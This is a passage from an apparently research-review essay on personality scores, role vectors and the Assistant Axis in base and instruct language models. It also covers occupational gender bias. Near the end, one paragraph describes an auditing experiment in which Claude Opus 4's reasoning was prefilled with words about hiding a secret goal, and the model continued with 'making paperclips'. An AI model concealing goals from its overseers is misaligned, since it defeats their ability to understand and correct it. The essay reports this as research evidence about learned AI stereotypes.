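|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 (50–58) | 69 (67–72) | 34 (20–47) | 48 (37–57) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 (67–75) | 75 (65–87) | 22 (19–24) | 17 (6–32) |
| Mistral 7B | 74 (66–80) | 71 (67–74) | 18 (17–19) | 12 (1–20) |
| OLMo 7B | 56 (48–65) | 57 (51–64) | 40 (30–47) | 60 (53–67) |
| Gemma 2B | 59 (49–74) | 67 (59–74) | 29 (17–43) | 46 (35–64) |

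Llama 2's psychopathy score of 48 is about what random answers would produce, and its other Dark Triad scores are also close to 50. It was not answering entirely at random, though, since it scored 76 for conscientiousness. The more capable Llama 3 and Mistral usually avoided the psychopathic options without any assistant training. Their default speaker may be fairly kind, but a model that is good at predicting exams might get the same scores, because the items ask for advice in an exam format and an answer key would probably contain sensible advice.

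Lee and colleagues also followed Llama 2 7B through two stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and conscientiousness by 10.4. It lowered extraversion by 22.9, Machiavellianism by 35.4, narcissism by 37.7 and psychopathy by 49.8. Preference training then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

These figures come from a single prompt template. With another of the three templates, fine-tuning lowered the psychopathy score by 24 points and preference training lowered it by 5.5, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but fine-tuning still had the larger one. Some of the drop probably came from the model learning to base its answers on the content of the options, since it started near chance.

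The contrast may also have more to do with the data than with the type of training. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label text as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the lean of the fine-tuning data matched the direction in which the model's score moved. The preference data had almost no lean, so it gave the model little reason to change. (Researchers have also used TRAIT on models trained on deliberately altered text, which a later section covers.)

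### *The Personality Illusion*

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, with their instruct versions. They used two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, which is a standard one for humans, and another on self-regulation. They had the models write a rating from 1 to 5 for each item, rather than comparing letter probabilities. The prompt for base models ended with "My rating is". Each model answered each item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). One of the system prompts was "You are a helpful assistant", so a third of the base models' answers followed text that had already introduced an assistant.

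The paper states that instruct models are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one lower in neuroticism than base models. The average scores differ in these directions, but the sizes seem to come from misreading the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts whether a set of trait scores came from an instruct model. The coefficients are 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism. The openness coefficient means that an increase of one standard deviation in openness, with the other traits held equal, multiplies the odds that the scores came from an instruct model by e^1.48, or about 4.4. It does not mean that the two groups' averages are 1.48 standard deviations apart.

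Instruct models also gave less variable answers on five of the six traits, all but agreeableness. Their answers were more coherent across traits too. In instruct models, all five personality traits were linked to self-regulation, mostly in the way psychologists find in people, while in base models only conscientiousness and agreeableness were linked to it.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. They gave 12 instruct models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, and a bad card ends the game. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and is then told that the user disagrees. Other tasks measured stereotyping, overconfidence and whether a model stood by its own confidence ratings. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant.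 Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links were in the expected direction. Telling models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had little effect on whether they gave in to the user.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result from nine evaluations. When models described their own behaviour, they mostly described AI assistants in general. Putting the question in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model.

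Han and colleagues ran the behavioural tasks only on instruct models, because those had more stable profiles. It is therefore unknown whether a base model's questionnaire scores predict anything about the text it writes. They are unlikely to be better predictors than an instruct model's scores, because they vary much more.

The two tests also give conflicting results on the effects of post-training. Han and colleagues found that it increases openness and reduces neuroticism. On TRAIT, Llama 3 8B, which both teams tested, fell from 75 to 58 in openness and rose from 22 to 36 in neuroticism between its base and instruct versions. The results probably differ because the tests use different kinds of questions, so "openness" on one is not the same quantity as on the other. An assistant might well rate itself as original and full of ideas and still give conventional advice to a visitor to a fair.

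Other evidence suggests that questionnaires with different names can also measure much the same thing. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across 45 questionnaires. It correlated strongly with several tests, including those of empathy, mindfulness and emotional control. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) interprets this dimension as the degree to which a model presents itself as having experiences at all.

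Plisiecki and colleagues then wrote a 48-item questionnaire based on how models actually respond. One of its two scales covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, and the other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and questionable ambitions. They gave it to 82 base models, the largest set of base-model scores so far, and compared 67 of them with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the warmth scale in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distress scale rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. The two scales were also harder to tell apart in base models, which suggests that post-training creates much of the structure the questionnaire measures.

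The most secure result in this literature is probably that post-training makes models describe themselves more warmly. There is less evidence about what base models were like beforehand. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that the method allowed base models to respond only with numbers from the rating scale, so it could not show what they would have written freely.

### Answer order and the average author

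The main objection to all these scores is that they may have little to do with the content of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that all the models, especially the smaller ones, favoured the answer labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, base models of every size gave each answer nearly the same probability.

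The census results count against the idea that a base model's answers reflect the average of the many people who wrote its training text. Most people would answer "no" when asked if they had given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models' answers were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Their answers about a person's sex were also split almost evenly, which happens to be right for that question.

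This is a serious problem for claims that a base model holds the views of a particular group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that models seem closest to whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers. The problem applies less directly to TRAIT, where each item describes a situation and some options are better advice than others. But its scoring can also make a slight preference look like a strong trait. A model that gave the kindest option a probability of 0.26 on every item, and the others slightly less, would score 100 for agreeableness.

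Even when a model does respond to the content, a score cannot distinguish one moderate character from a mixture of extreme ones. Suppose that half of a model's possible speakers are extraverts, who agree with 90% of statements about enjoying company, and half are introverts, who agree with 10%. The model will agree with a single statement half the time, as it would if every speaker were undecided. The difference appears with a second statement. After one agreement, the speaker is an extravert with probability 0.9, so the chance of another agreement is

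0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

For the undecided speaker it would still be 0.5. Asking each item separately, as most studies do, hides this difference.

The shifts that Caron and Srivastava found after a single answered item look more like the mixture, though copying may explain some of them. Hsu and colleagues provide better evidence. They had models answer questionnaires as particular students. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the correlations between traits were about as strong overall as among the students themselves. In the instruct version, they were about 35% stronger than among the students. A base model's answers can therefore carry a good deal of information about personality when the prompt specifies a person, but may carry very little when it doesn't.

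### What a stable personality would look like

At a minimum, a model's answers to a personality test should stay the same after changes that have nothing to do with personality. Lee and colleagues tested this on eight post-trained models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 62% of answers on the Big Five Inventory and 34% of answers to TRAIT's Big Five items. Paraphrasing the items changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests. They did not report these rates for base models.

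Differences between models should also be larger than the variation within each one. Agreeableness scores on TRAIT don't meet this requirement. Gemma 2B scored from 49 to 74 depending on the prompt template, a range that contains the average score of every other base model in the table. Psychopathy scores separate some models more clearly, since Mistral never scored above 20 and OLMo never scored below 53, although OLMo's scores may mostly reflect guessing.

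Plisiecki and colleagues show that a well-designed test can give much more consistent scores with post-trained models. They wrote three versions of their questionnaire with no sentences in common. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. When they repeated one version eight months later, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.93. These figures come from 41 post-trained models, and there are no equivalent figures for base models.

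A reasonable standard for a stable personality in a base model is a consistent tendency toward the same traits across many openings that leave the speaker's character undecided, in free writing as well as in ratings. The traits should still vary with the kind of text, since a model as cheerful in an obituary as in a holiday postcard would predict text poorly.

### Whether a base model has a default character

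People who have spent time with base models disagree about whether the models have personas by default. Some think base models are impersonal, and that their output may contain one voice, several or none, depending on the genre. On this view, a voice lasts only as long as the text supports it, and a character stays consistent only if its description is kept in the prompt. They sometimes cite GPT-J, an early open model. Others, who converse with more recent base models, report that these do have default personas and that post-training adds the impersonal manner.

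Some of this disagreement is about words. A model can have personas by default in the sense that it writes as some person whenever it writes dialogue, without writing as the same person each time. Only the claim that the same person recurs conflicts with the text-machine view. Conversations are poor evidence for that claim because the user's messages already contain a lot of information about who is likely to reply. The models may also differ. Recent base models have often been trained on instructions and chatbot transcripts, which could make one kind of speaker more common.

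Šekrst made some of the few measurements of whom "I" refers to in a base model's writing. She sampled 42,500 continuations from versions of Pythia-410M, a small model whose training text predates most chatbot transcripts. She asked ten questions about inner life in five ways, including plainly and as part of a story about a chatbot. The speaker claimed to be an AI in only 62 continuations (0.15%), and all 62 claims seemed accidental on inspection. Otherwise, "I" tended to be a human speaker suggested by the prompt, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

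The training data for the base version of OLMo 2 1B included some chatbot transcripts. A speaker claimed to be an AI in 765 of the model's roughly 40,000 continuations, and nearly three quarters of those were in the story about a chatbot. When the prompt contained only the question, a speaker claimed to be an AI in 0.8% of continuations.

These results support the view that the context determines who is speaking, at least in small models. They do not rule out a default character in larger models, and they do not show whether the human speakers tended to be kind, anxious or outgoing. The continuations were also not truly unprompted, since a question about consciousness makes a certain kind of speaker more likely. Openings like "People would say I am", which Lu and colleagues used in their steering experiments, constrain the speaker less.

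Even after post-training, a model can still write about itself as if it were human. When Šekrst asked the final instruct version of OLMo 2 1B to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. The same model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples when asked directly, usually calling itself "an AI language model".

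## Occupations and social roles in base models

Base models can write as people in many occupations, and some evidence suggests that the occupations closest to an AI assistant are helping professions such as therapist, coach and consultant. Most of this evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who identified a direction that separates an instruct model's default Assistant from the other characters it can play. They called this direction the Assistant Axis and steered two base models along it. The speakers in the base models' text then described supportive or professional jobs more often and religious purposes less often.

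Base models therefore already respond to part of what distinguishes the Assistant. It is less clear whether that part is a helpful character or something shallower, such as a professional writing style.

### Role vectors and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, an instruct model, to help create their list of 275 roles. The list includes ordinary jobs such as engineer and accountant, social positions such as amateur and teenager, and things that are not people, such as ghost, virus and wind.

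They wrote five instructions for each role, such as one to act as an engineer who optimises systems, and asked an instruct model questions that might bring the role out. An AI judge gave each answer 0 if it was a refusal, 1 if it declined the role but offered related help, 2 if it came from an AI with some of the role's qualities, and 3 if it was fully in character.

A role vector is the model's average activation over its answers in a role. If hᵢ is the average activation over the tokens of answer i, the vector for role k is

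rₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ hᵢ

where nₖ is the number of answers. There were more vectors than roles (448 for the instruct version of Gemma 2 27B, for example), probably because the researchers averaged partly and fully played versions of a role separately.

To find the main differences between roles, they used principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average of all the vectors from each vector, then finds the direction along which the results vary most, the first component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Here is an invented example with four roles and two activations per token.

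| Role | Role vector | After subtracting the average, (10, 10) | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (18, 16) | (8, 6) | 10 |
| Prophet | (2, 4) | (−8, −6) | −10 |
| Tutor | (7, 14) | (−3, 4) | 0 |
| Chef | (13, 6) | (3, −4) | 0 |

The first component is (0.8, 0.6). The squared scores along it add up to 200, out of 250 for both directions, so it explains 80% of the variation. The mathematics does not determine what the component means, so a researcher has to look at which roles lie at each end and suggest a name, perhaps "technical versus mystical" in this case.

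A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but relatively few components account for most of the differences between roles. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components to explain 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three instruct models, the first component ran from roles like evaluator, consultant and analyst to roles like ghost, hermit and bohemian. The default Assistant was at the same end as the consultant.

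The Assistant Axis is a simpler calculation. If d is the model's average activation when it answers as its default Assistant, and K is the number of role vectors, then

axis = d − (1/K) Σₖ rₖ.

In the invented example, if d is (15, 10), the axis is (15, 10) − (10, 10) = (5, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first component. In the three real models, the similarity at the middle layer was above 0.71, so the two directions are related but can be up to about 45 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis because the first component does not always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, that component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others.

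Steering an instruct model along the axis changes who seems to be speaking. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, its answer named Alibaba's Tongyi Lab as its developer. When they steered it away from the Assistant, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering tended to produce a mystical, poetic voice in all three models.

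The axis also depends on the choice of roles. If an accountant at (18, 12) replaced the prophet in the table, the average role would move to (14, 12) and the axis would rotate about 63 degrees, to (1, −2). Replacing one of hundreds of vectors would matter far less, but the full list contains many bards, wraiths and oracles, so an axis that subtracts the average role will point away from mystical language almost regardless of what the Assistant is like. With a list of office jobs, the same formula might give an axis that has little to do with religion.

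Subtracting the average role also removes whatever the Assistant shares with the characters it plays, which could be a lot. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B when it answered as the Assistant, answered as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote stories. At a middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 substantially active features with the assigned characters but only 7 with the stories.

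When the researchers amplified some features, the model talked or behaved like the Assistant. The five such features at the middle layer and two at the late layer remained partly active when the model played a character in a chat, but none were active in the stories. Although the sample is small, this suggests that the model is still partly acting as the Assistant when it plays a character in a chat. An axis that contrasted the Assistant with characters in stories might therefore capture more of what is distinctive about the Assistant. Stories are also closer to what a base model normally writes.

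### Reading the same text with a base model

Lu and colleagues tested whether the base version of Gemma 2 27B organises roles in the same way as the instruct version. They ran the instruct version's existing answers through the base model, recorded its activations, and used them to recalculate the role vectors and components.

The base model's top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The default Assistant lay at one end of the first component in both models. For every role, the two models' vectors had a similarity above 0.99.

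The figure of 0.99 is probably the least informative. If the researchers compared the averages without first subtracting what all roles have in common, we would expect high similarities even between different roles. In the table above, the engineer and the prophet are exact opposites once the average is subtracted, yet their original vectors, (18, 16) and (2, 4), have a cosine similarity of 0.93. Interpreting a score of 0.99 for the same role requires knowing the typical score for two different roles, which Lu and colleagues do not report alongside it.

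The similarities between components are better evidence, because principal component analysis does remove the average. They show that the two models distinguish these answers in much the same way. But both models were given the same text, in which an instruct model playing a bard writes verse and one playing an engineer writes about systems and efficiency. Any reasonably good language model would need to distinguish verse from prose about engineering, whether or not it represents bards and engineers as kinds of people. The instruct model also determined how each character sounds, so the text may reflect how it represents an engineer more than how the base model does.

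The base and post-trained networks are also closely related, because post-training starts from the base model's parameters. If post-training changes those parameters only modestly, the same text will produce similar activations in both networks.

One way to measure how much of the result comes from the text itself would be to run the same text through an untrained network. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies this idea to gender, counting a layer as biased only if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from a network of the same design with random parameters. A similar test for roles could not compare directions directly, because the activations of unrelated networks do not line up, but it could compare the order of the roles along each component. If an untrained network also put the engineers at one end and the bards at the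 other, differences in vocabulary would be enough to explain much of the result.

A more direct test would have the base model write its own text for each role. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for traits by having base models continue passages about Alex. The same method could work for passages that introduce Alex as a nurse or a priest.

Still, the activations a base model has after reading an engineer's paragraph are the ones it uses to predict the engineer's next word. If those activations differ systematically between engineers and bards, the model can use the difference when it continues the text. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that post-training left the main distinctions between these texts in place, at least in one model. It gives weaker evidence that the base model would invent the same characters by itself.

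The paper's lists of roles at the ends of each component do not reliably show which occupations the base model groups together, because one of the lists is probably mislabelled. The list for the base model is the same as the one given elsewhere in the paper for the instruct version of Gemma, but the comparison table gives a different list for the instruct version.

### Steering base models towards the Assistant

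Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects what base models write. They extracted it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They then had the base models continue five openings. Three concern the speaker's purpose:

- "My job is to"
- "My purpose is to"
- "I exist to"

The other two concern the speaker's traits:

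- "I would describe myself as"
- "People would say I am"

There were 400 completions for each combination of opening and steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each one in a few words. These summaries were used to create a set of broader labels, which Claude then assigned to the completions in a second pass. Each completion about purpose received exactly one of ten labels.

| Purpose label | Examples of speakers it covers |
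|---|---|
| Mental health | Therapist, social worker, grief counsellor |
| Coaching | Life coach, personal trainer, mentor |
| Religious | Pastor, psychic, tarot reader, energy healer |
| Professional | Estate agent, lawyer, accountant, consultant |
| Creative and technical | Blogger, designer, software engineer |
| Medical | Doctor, nurse, dietitian |
| Education and research | Teacher, student, librarian |
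| Relational | Parent, friend, pet owner |
| Service work | Chef, hairstylist, police officer, politician |
| Other | Vague or unintelligible answers |

None of these labels describes an AI, so a speaker who claimed to be one would probably have counted as "other".

Each completion about traits could receive up to three of ten labels. Five were the Big Five traits, with openness also covering intelligence and talent. The others were introversion, confidence, physical qualities, identity (being a mother or a gamer, for example) and "other".

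The labels came from the base models' own completions, so they suggest that "My job is to" and similar openings can lead to speakers as varied as a tarot reader, an estate agent and someone writing a dating profile.

Steering towards the Assistant made speakers in both models describe supportive and professional work more often, such as therapy, consulting and coaching. Religious and spiritual purposes became significantly less common. Speakers in both models also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often, which counted as agreeableness.

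Agreeableness seems to be the common element, while other trait changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers less often described themselves as energetic or outgoing, or as anxious, impatient or stubborn. Llama's speakers less often mentioned being creative, curious or open-minded. These profiles would probably be more alike if the axis picked out one well-defined helpful character that all base models share.

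Chance is unlikely to explain big shifts, though their cause is harder to determine. The three purpose openings together gave 1,200 completions per model at each strength, so the margin of error is roughly two percentage points for a label that covers 10% or 20% of them.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful and harmless human personas already present in base models, and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI. The experiment supports the first half of this better than it supports the word "mainly". The axis from an instruct model can be written as

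axis = p + q

where p is a part that the base model's later layers respond to, and q is a part they ignore because it acquired a function only during post-training. Steering a base model shows only the effects of p. If q were much the larger part, the completions would still describe therapists and consultants, although it might take stronger steering to produce them. The experiment can therefore show that something in the axis was already meaningful to the base model, but it cannot show how much.

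Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved their trait vectors the other way, from the base model to the instruct model. This avoids part of this problem, because a vector from a base model cannot contain anything that post-training added. They conclude that the Assistant is closer to a particular combination of traits formed in pretraining than to a new representation. But they did not extract a vector for the Assistant or for any occupation, so their evidence for this conclusion is that separate traits survive post-training.

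### Whether the shift is about helpfulness

Lu and colleagues do not report steering base models in random directions, a control that Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran for traits. Without it, we can't tell whether strong steering in any direction would make a base model write more conventional text, with fewer psychics and more consultants. Such a general effect seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shift towards supportive work and agreeable traits appeared in two model families with different training data. A random control would still be easy to run and would show how much of the drop in religious purposes is specific to the axis.

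Repeating the experiment with the first principal component comes closest to a control. In Gemma, steering along this component increased professional occupations more than steering along the axis had, and produced fewer mental health occupations. Religious purposes again became less common, and the traits leaned slightly more towards conscientiousness and less towards agreeableness. In Llama 3.1 70B, where the component did not clearly separate the Assistant from other roles, the results were ambiguous.

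The prominence of therapists looks rather fragile, because two directions that both separate the Assistant from other characters pushed Gemma towards different occupations, one more caring and the other more businesslike. The move away from religion was more consistent, but the choice of roles also made it the most likely result, because the researchers subtracted an average of characters that included prophets and oracles.

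A change of genre could explain much of what remains. Base models learn from web pages, and someone who writes "My job is to" on a web page is often advertising a service. Therapists, coaches and consultants write many such pages. If the axis mainly represents clear, polite, professional prose, steering along it would make this genre more likely, and with it the helpful occupations. The speakers would call themselves friendly and caring because people selling their services usually do.

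The genre and persona explanations are hard to separate because a persona includes a manner of speaking, but they predict different effects of steering. If the axis represents helpfulness, steering should make a character in a novel more willing to help a stranger, even in dialogue without business language. If it represents professional prose, steering should also make professional texts that aren't especially kind more likely, such as an estate agent's contract or an insurance policy. The five openings can't distinguish between these explanations because they all prompt a self-description.

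The labelling also affects the result for mixed roles. The judge was instructed to classify these by their main function or noun, so a "Spiritual Business Coach" counted as a coach. A change from "spiritual healer" to "spiritual coach" would therefore register as a move from religion to coaching, even if the speaker offered much the same thing. The published chart also shows only some of the labels, so other changes are harder to see.

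Anthropic gives a stronger version of these findings in its web summary of the research. According to the summary, the researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from base models as well as from their instruct versions, and the axes looked "very similar". In the paper, the researchers extracted role vectors and components from only one base model, Gemma, using only text that its instruct version had written. For the experiment in which therapists and coaches became more common, they used the axis from the instruct models. The paper gives similarity figures for one model, although the summary refers to "models".

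The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, omits a sentence from an earlier version about finding the axis in pretrained models. Lu and colleagues may have just been shortening the abstract, so the omission is not a reason to think they withdrew the claim. But the base-model experiments were a fairly small part of a paper mostly about keeping instruct models in character, and their results have not been tested as broadly as the main ones.

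These two base models seem to link the Assistant's direction with agreeable speakers in secular, service-oriented jobs. This is useful evidence about which human characters post-training might build on, but it does not show that a base model writes as such people by default.

### What occupations bring with them

A base model also learns what people in an occupation tend to be like. The best-studied example is gender. Many occupations in the training text appear mostly with men or mostly with women.

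An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for a gender direction in three instruct models and one base model, OLMo 7B. The researchers placed both words from each of nine pairs, such as "she" and "he", in thousands of Wikipedia sentences and recorded the activations. They used the first principal component of the differences as the gender direction.

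They tested this direction on 470 first names, labelling each by whether most people with that name in US records are women. For OLMo, a probe that used only a name's position along the direction predicted the label correctly 81% of the time. A probe that used all the activations was right 77% of the time, and one that used a random direction was right 56% of the time. The single direction may have done better because a probe with thousands of inputs can easily overfit when trained on only about 330 names.

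An and colleagues then added an occupation, using prompts like "Question: Robin is a nurse. Is Robin male or female? Answer: Robin is". The name appears before and after the occupation. Because the model reads from left to right, the occupation cannot affect its activations at the first mention of Robin, so comparing them with the activations at a later mention shows what the occupation changed. The researchers used 28 occupations and included "person" as a neutral comparison.

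In all four models, occupations held mostly by women moved the second mention towards the feminine end and those held mostly by men towards the masculine end. The predicted answers shifted in the same direction. The three instruct models mostly kept their original judgment for strongly gendered names, but OLMo's judgment shifted for those names too.

Post-training may teach a model to give more weight to names than to stereotypes, but these results are not enough to show it. OLMo is only one base model, and the three instruct models come from other developers and have different training data. The question-and-answer format may also suit OLMo less well than the instruct models. Comparing OLMo with its own instruct version would be much more informative.

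These results show that a base model's representation of an occupation is connected to its representation of the person. Steering that makes the speaker more likely to be a therapist may also change the speaker's probable gender, and perhaps age, education and manner. Lu and colleagues sorted completions by purpose and trait, so their labels would miss most of these changes.

In a related test, An and colleagues gave the models biographies without names or pronouns, inserted each of the 470 names, and asked for the person's occupation. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B identified pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. For a biography of someone who writes daily devotions for sports fans, the model answered "pastor" when the name was Luis and "journalist" when it was Alejandra.

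The activations only partly predicted these errors. The internal measure of bias was the link between a name's gender score and the probability of the correct job. Across occupations, its correlation with the bias in the answers was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral 7B. The measure did not show the bias found in the answers for nurses and journalists, and it showed a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the answers.

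A gender probe can also rely on occupations named in the text. If most of the nurses in the training examples are women, the probe can succeed by detecting the word "nurse". *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines this risk in GPT-2 models, BERT and Qwen 2.5 7B. It gives neutral sentences about 16 professions, including carpenter and librarian, gender labels that match the stereotype to varying degrees. When every label follows the stereotype, a probe can get them all right just by recognising the profession. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect nursing might be detecting references to women.

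### Where an instruct model's occupational associations come from

An instruct model that links nurses with women, or helpfulness with therapists, may have learned this in pretraining or from post-training data, which also depict people in occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines both sources in Olmo 3 7B. It compares stories written by the base model and three successive post-trained versions, and counts how often the supervised fine-tuning examples present people in 15 occupations as male or female. For most of the 15, the examples present mainly men. Fine-tuning could therefore strengthen a stereotype or introduce a new one, so an association in an instruct model is weak evidence about its base model unless someone has tested both.

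Post-training examples written in the manner of consultants and tutors could strengthen the link between the Assistant and those occupations, which is a further reason for caution about an axis extracted from instruct models. The base models' response shows that some of the link existed before post-training, but its strength in an instruct model may come from both pretraining and post-training.

Research on models that process images has compared base and instruct versions more directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found roughly the same internal gender associations in both, and concluded that post-training amplifies an existing asymmetry instead of creating it. However, it traced the associations to the part of the network that processes images, not to the language model. The result fits the general pattern that post-training keeps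 what pretraining learned, but it provides little evidence about how text alone shapes a model's idea of a nurse.

Most of these studies concern the occupation of someone in the text. In a conversation, a model may also need to represent the occupation of the person it is answering. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied this in three instruct models. They averaged activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences from beginners. The resulting direction represents the user's expertise.

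The test used 2,000 questions from 20 professions, with an added sentence giving the user's job. Users generally scored higher for expertise when their job matched the question, such as a developer asking about code, than when they worked in an unrelated field. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, steering towards expertise made answers harder to read, and steering away from it made them simpler.

The same direction also affected the models' judgments about other people. Without steering, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of candidates for an IT job. When Fuentes and Mueller steered it away from expertise, it accepted 41%. They also report that the user's gender and race influenced the internal expertise score even where the answers showed no difference, though according to the caption of their main chart, differences by gender and race were not significant.

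Fuentes and Mueller did not test base models, so it is unknown whether the direction exists before post-training. There is good reason to expect something like it, because human writers adjust to their readers. A doctor writes about an illness differently to a colleague than to a patient, and a model could predict both kinds of letter better if it represented the intended reader. If base models do this, they have learned which jobs exist and also how a consultant or therapist responds to a particular client, which is closer to what an assistant has to do.

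## Whether base models contain a concept of an AI assistant

Base models very probably represent human assistants, helpful professionals and the artificial agents that people write about, such as Amazon's Alexa, but they seem to lack an AI assistant character that speaks by default. The claim that a base model has no concept of an AI assistant is therefore right if it refers to a default speaker and probably wrong otherwise, at least for models trained on recent web text. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mainly searched base models for the origins of features that instruct models use and have seldom studied AI characters in base models for their own sake.

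### Four meanings of "assistant"

| Meaning | Text that calls for it | Whether base models have it |
|---|---|---|
| The human job | An advert for an office assistant | Almost certainly |
| The helpful professional | A therapist's web page | Yes, in the two models that researchers steered |
| Artificial agents in text | A story about a spaceship's talking computer | Very probably, if the training text describes them |
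| The Assistant as default speaker | Any text that leaves the speaker open | Apparently not, in the few small models tested |

Hardly any studies have directly tested whether base models have a concept of the human job of assistant, perhaps because the answer seems obvious. Job adverts, CVs and office novels often mention assistants, and a model that couldn't tell an assistant from a manager would predict these texts badly. "Assistant" is one of the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues used. In Gemma 2 27B, it lay at the same end of the third component as teacher, tutor and instructor, which seems to fit the human job. However, this result comes from the list that the paper probably mislabels, so it may not describe the base model.

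The evidence for helpful professionals comes mostly from steering base models along the Assistant Axis, which made therapists and consultants more common.

Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues' finding that features for chatbots are commonly active when a user talks to the Assistant. Some of these features also respond to text about Alexa, and others to text about computer-controlled characters in video games. An instruct model is unlikely to have learned much about video-game characters in post-training, so it probably learned these features in pretraining.

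Part of a model's concept of an AI assistant also seems to come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an instruct model, what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a runaway AI in a well-known thought experiment. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. It more likely comes from writing about dangerous AIs, among which they also mention HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because the prompt called for an AI with a secret, the answer reveals little about Claude's usual behaviour, but it is good evidence that the network learned what AIs in stories are like.

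Having a concept of an AI assistant is different from writing as one. An instruct model writes as the Assistant unless something in the prompt suggests another speaker, while Šekrst's small base models rarely wrote as an AI when given only a question.

### What would show that a concept is missing

Someone who claims that a base model has no concept of, say, a voice assistant would ideally show four things:

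- Probes cannot distinguish passages about voice assistants from similar passages about human receptionists.
- A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model has no feature for voice assistants.
- Steering with a direction for voice assistants does not make the base model write about them.
- The base model cannot continue a story about a voice assistant sensibly, even with a well-chosen prompt.

Each test can fail even when the model has the concept. A probe may use the wrong layer or too few examples, and a prompt may be badly written. Steering usually requires a direction from another source, often the instruct model, and the base model may represent the concept along a different direction.

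Autoencoders also learn only a limited number of features, so a rare concept may have no feature of its own. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) says that even Anthropic's largest autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A base model might also represent an AI assistant by combining features for machines, politeness and answering questions, in which case a search for a single feature would find nothing.

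A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have a concept or not, and that a method finds the concept 40% of the time if it is there and never if it isn't. One success would settle the matter. After one failure, the probability that the model has the concept is still

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

If four independent methods of this quality all failed, that would lower it to about 11%. The real figure would be higher because the methods are not independent, since several of them assume that a concept corresponds to one direction.

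The training text can provide stronger evidence that a base model lacks the concept of an AI assistant than any of these tests can. A model trained only on writing from before computers could not have learned about Alexa, though it could have learned about butlers and secretaries.

Only the prompting test directly addresses whether a base model's default speaker is an AI. Researchers would need to give the model openings that don't specify the speaker and count how often the speaker in its continuation is an AI.

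### Missing AI speakers in the steering experiment

Lu and colleagues came close to running this test when they had base models complete openings such as "I exist to". But none of their labels for a speaker's purpose describes an AI, so some of the speakers could have been AIs without the results showing it. Most chatbots would probably have been labeled "other", and one that described itself as a writing tool might have been labeled as creative or technical work.

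This is less serious than it sounds, because the labels came from summaries of the completions. If a quarter of the speakers had claimed to be AIs, the researchers would presumably have noticed and added a label for AIs.

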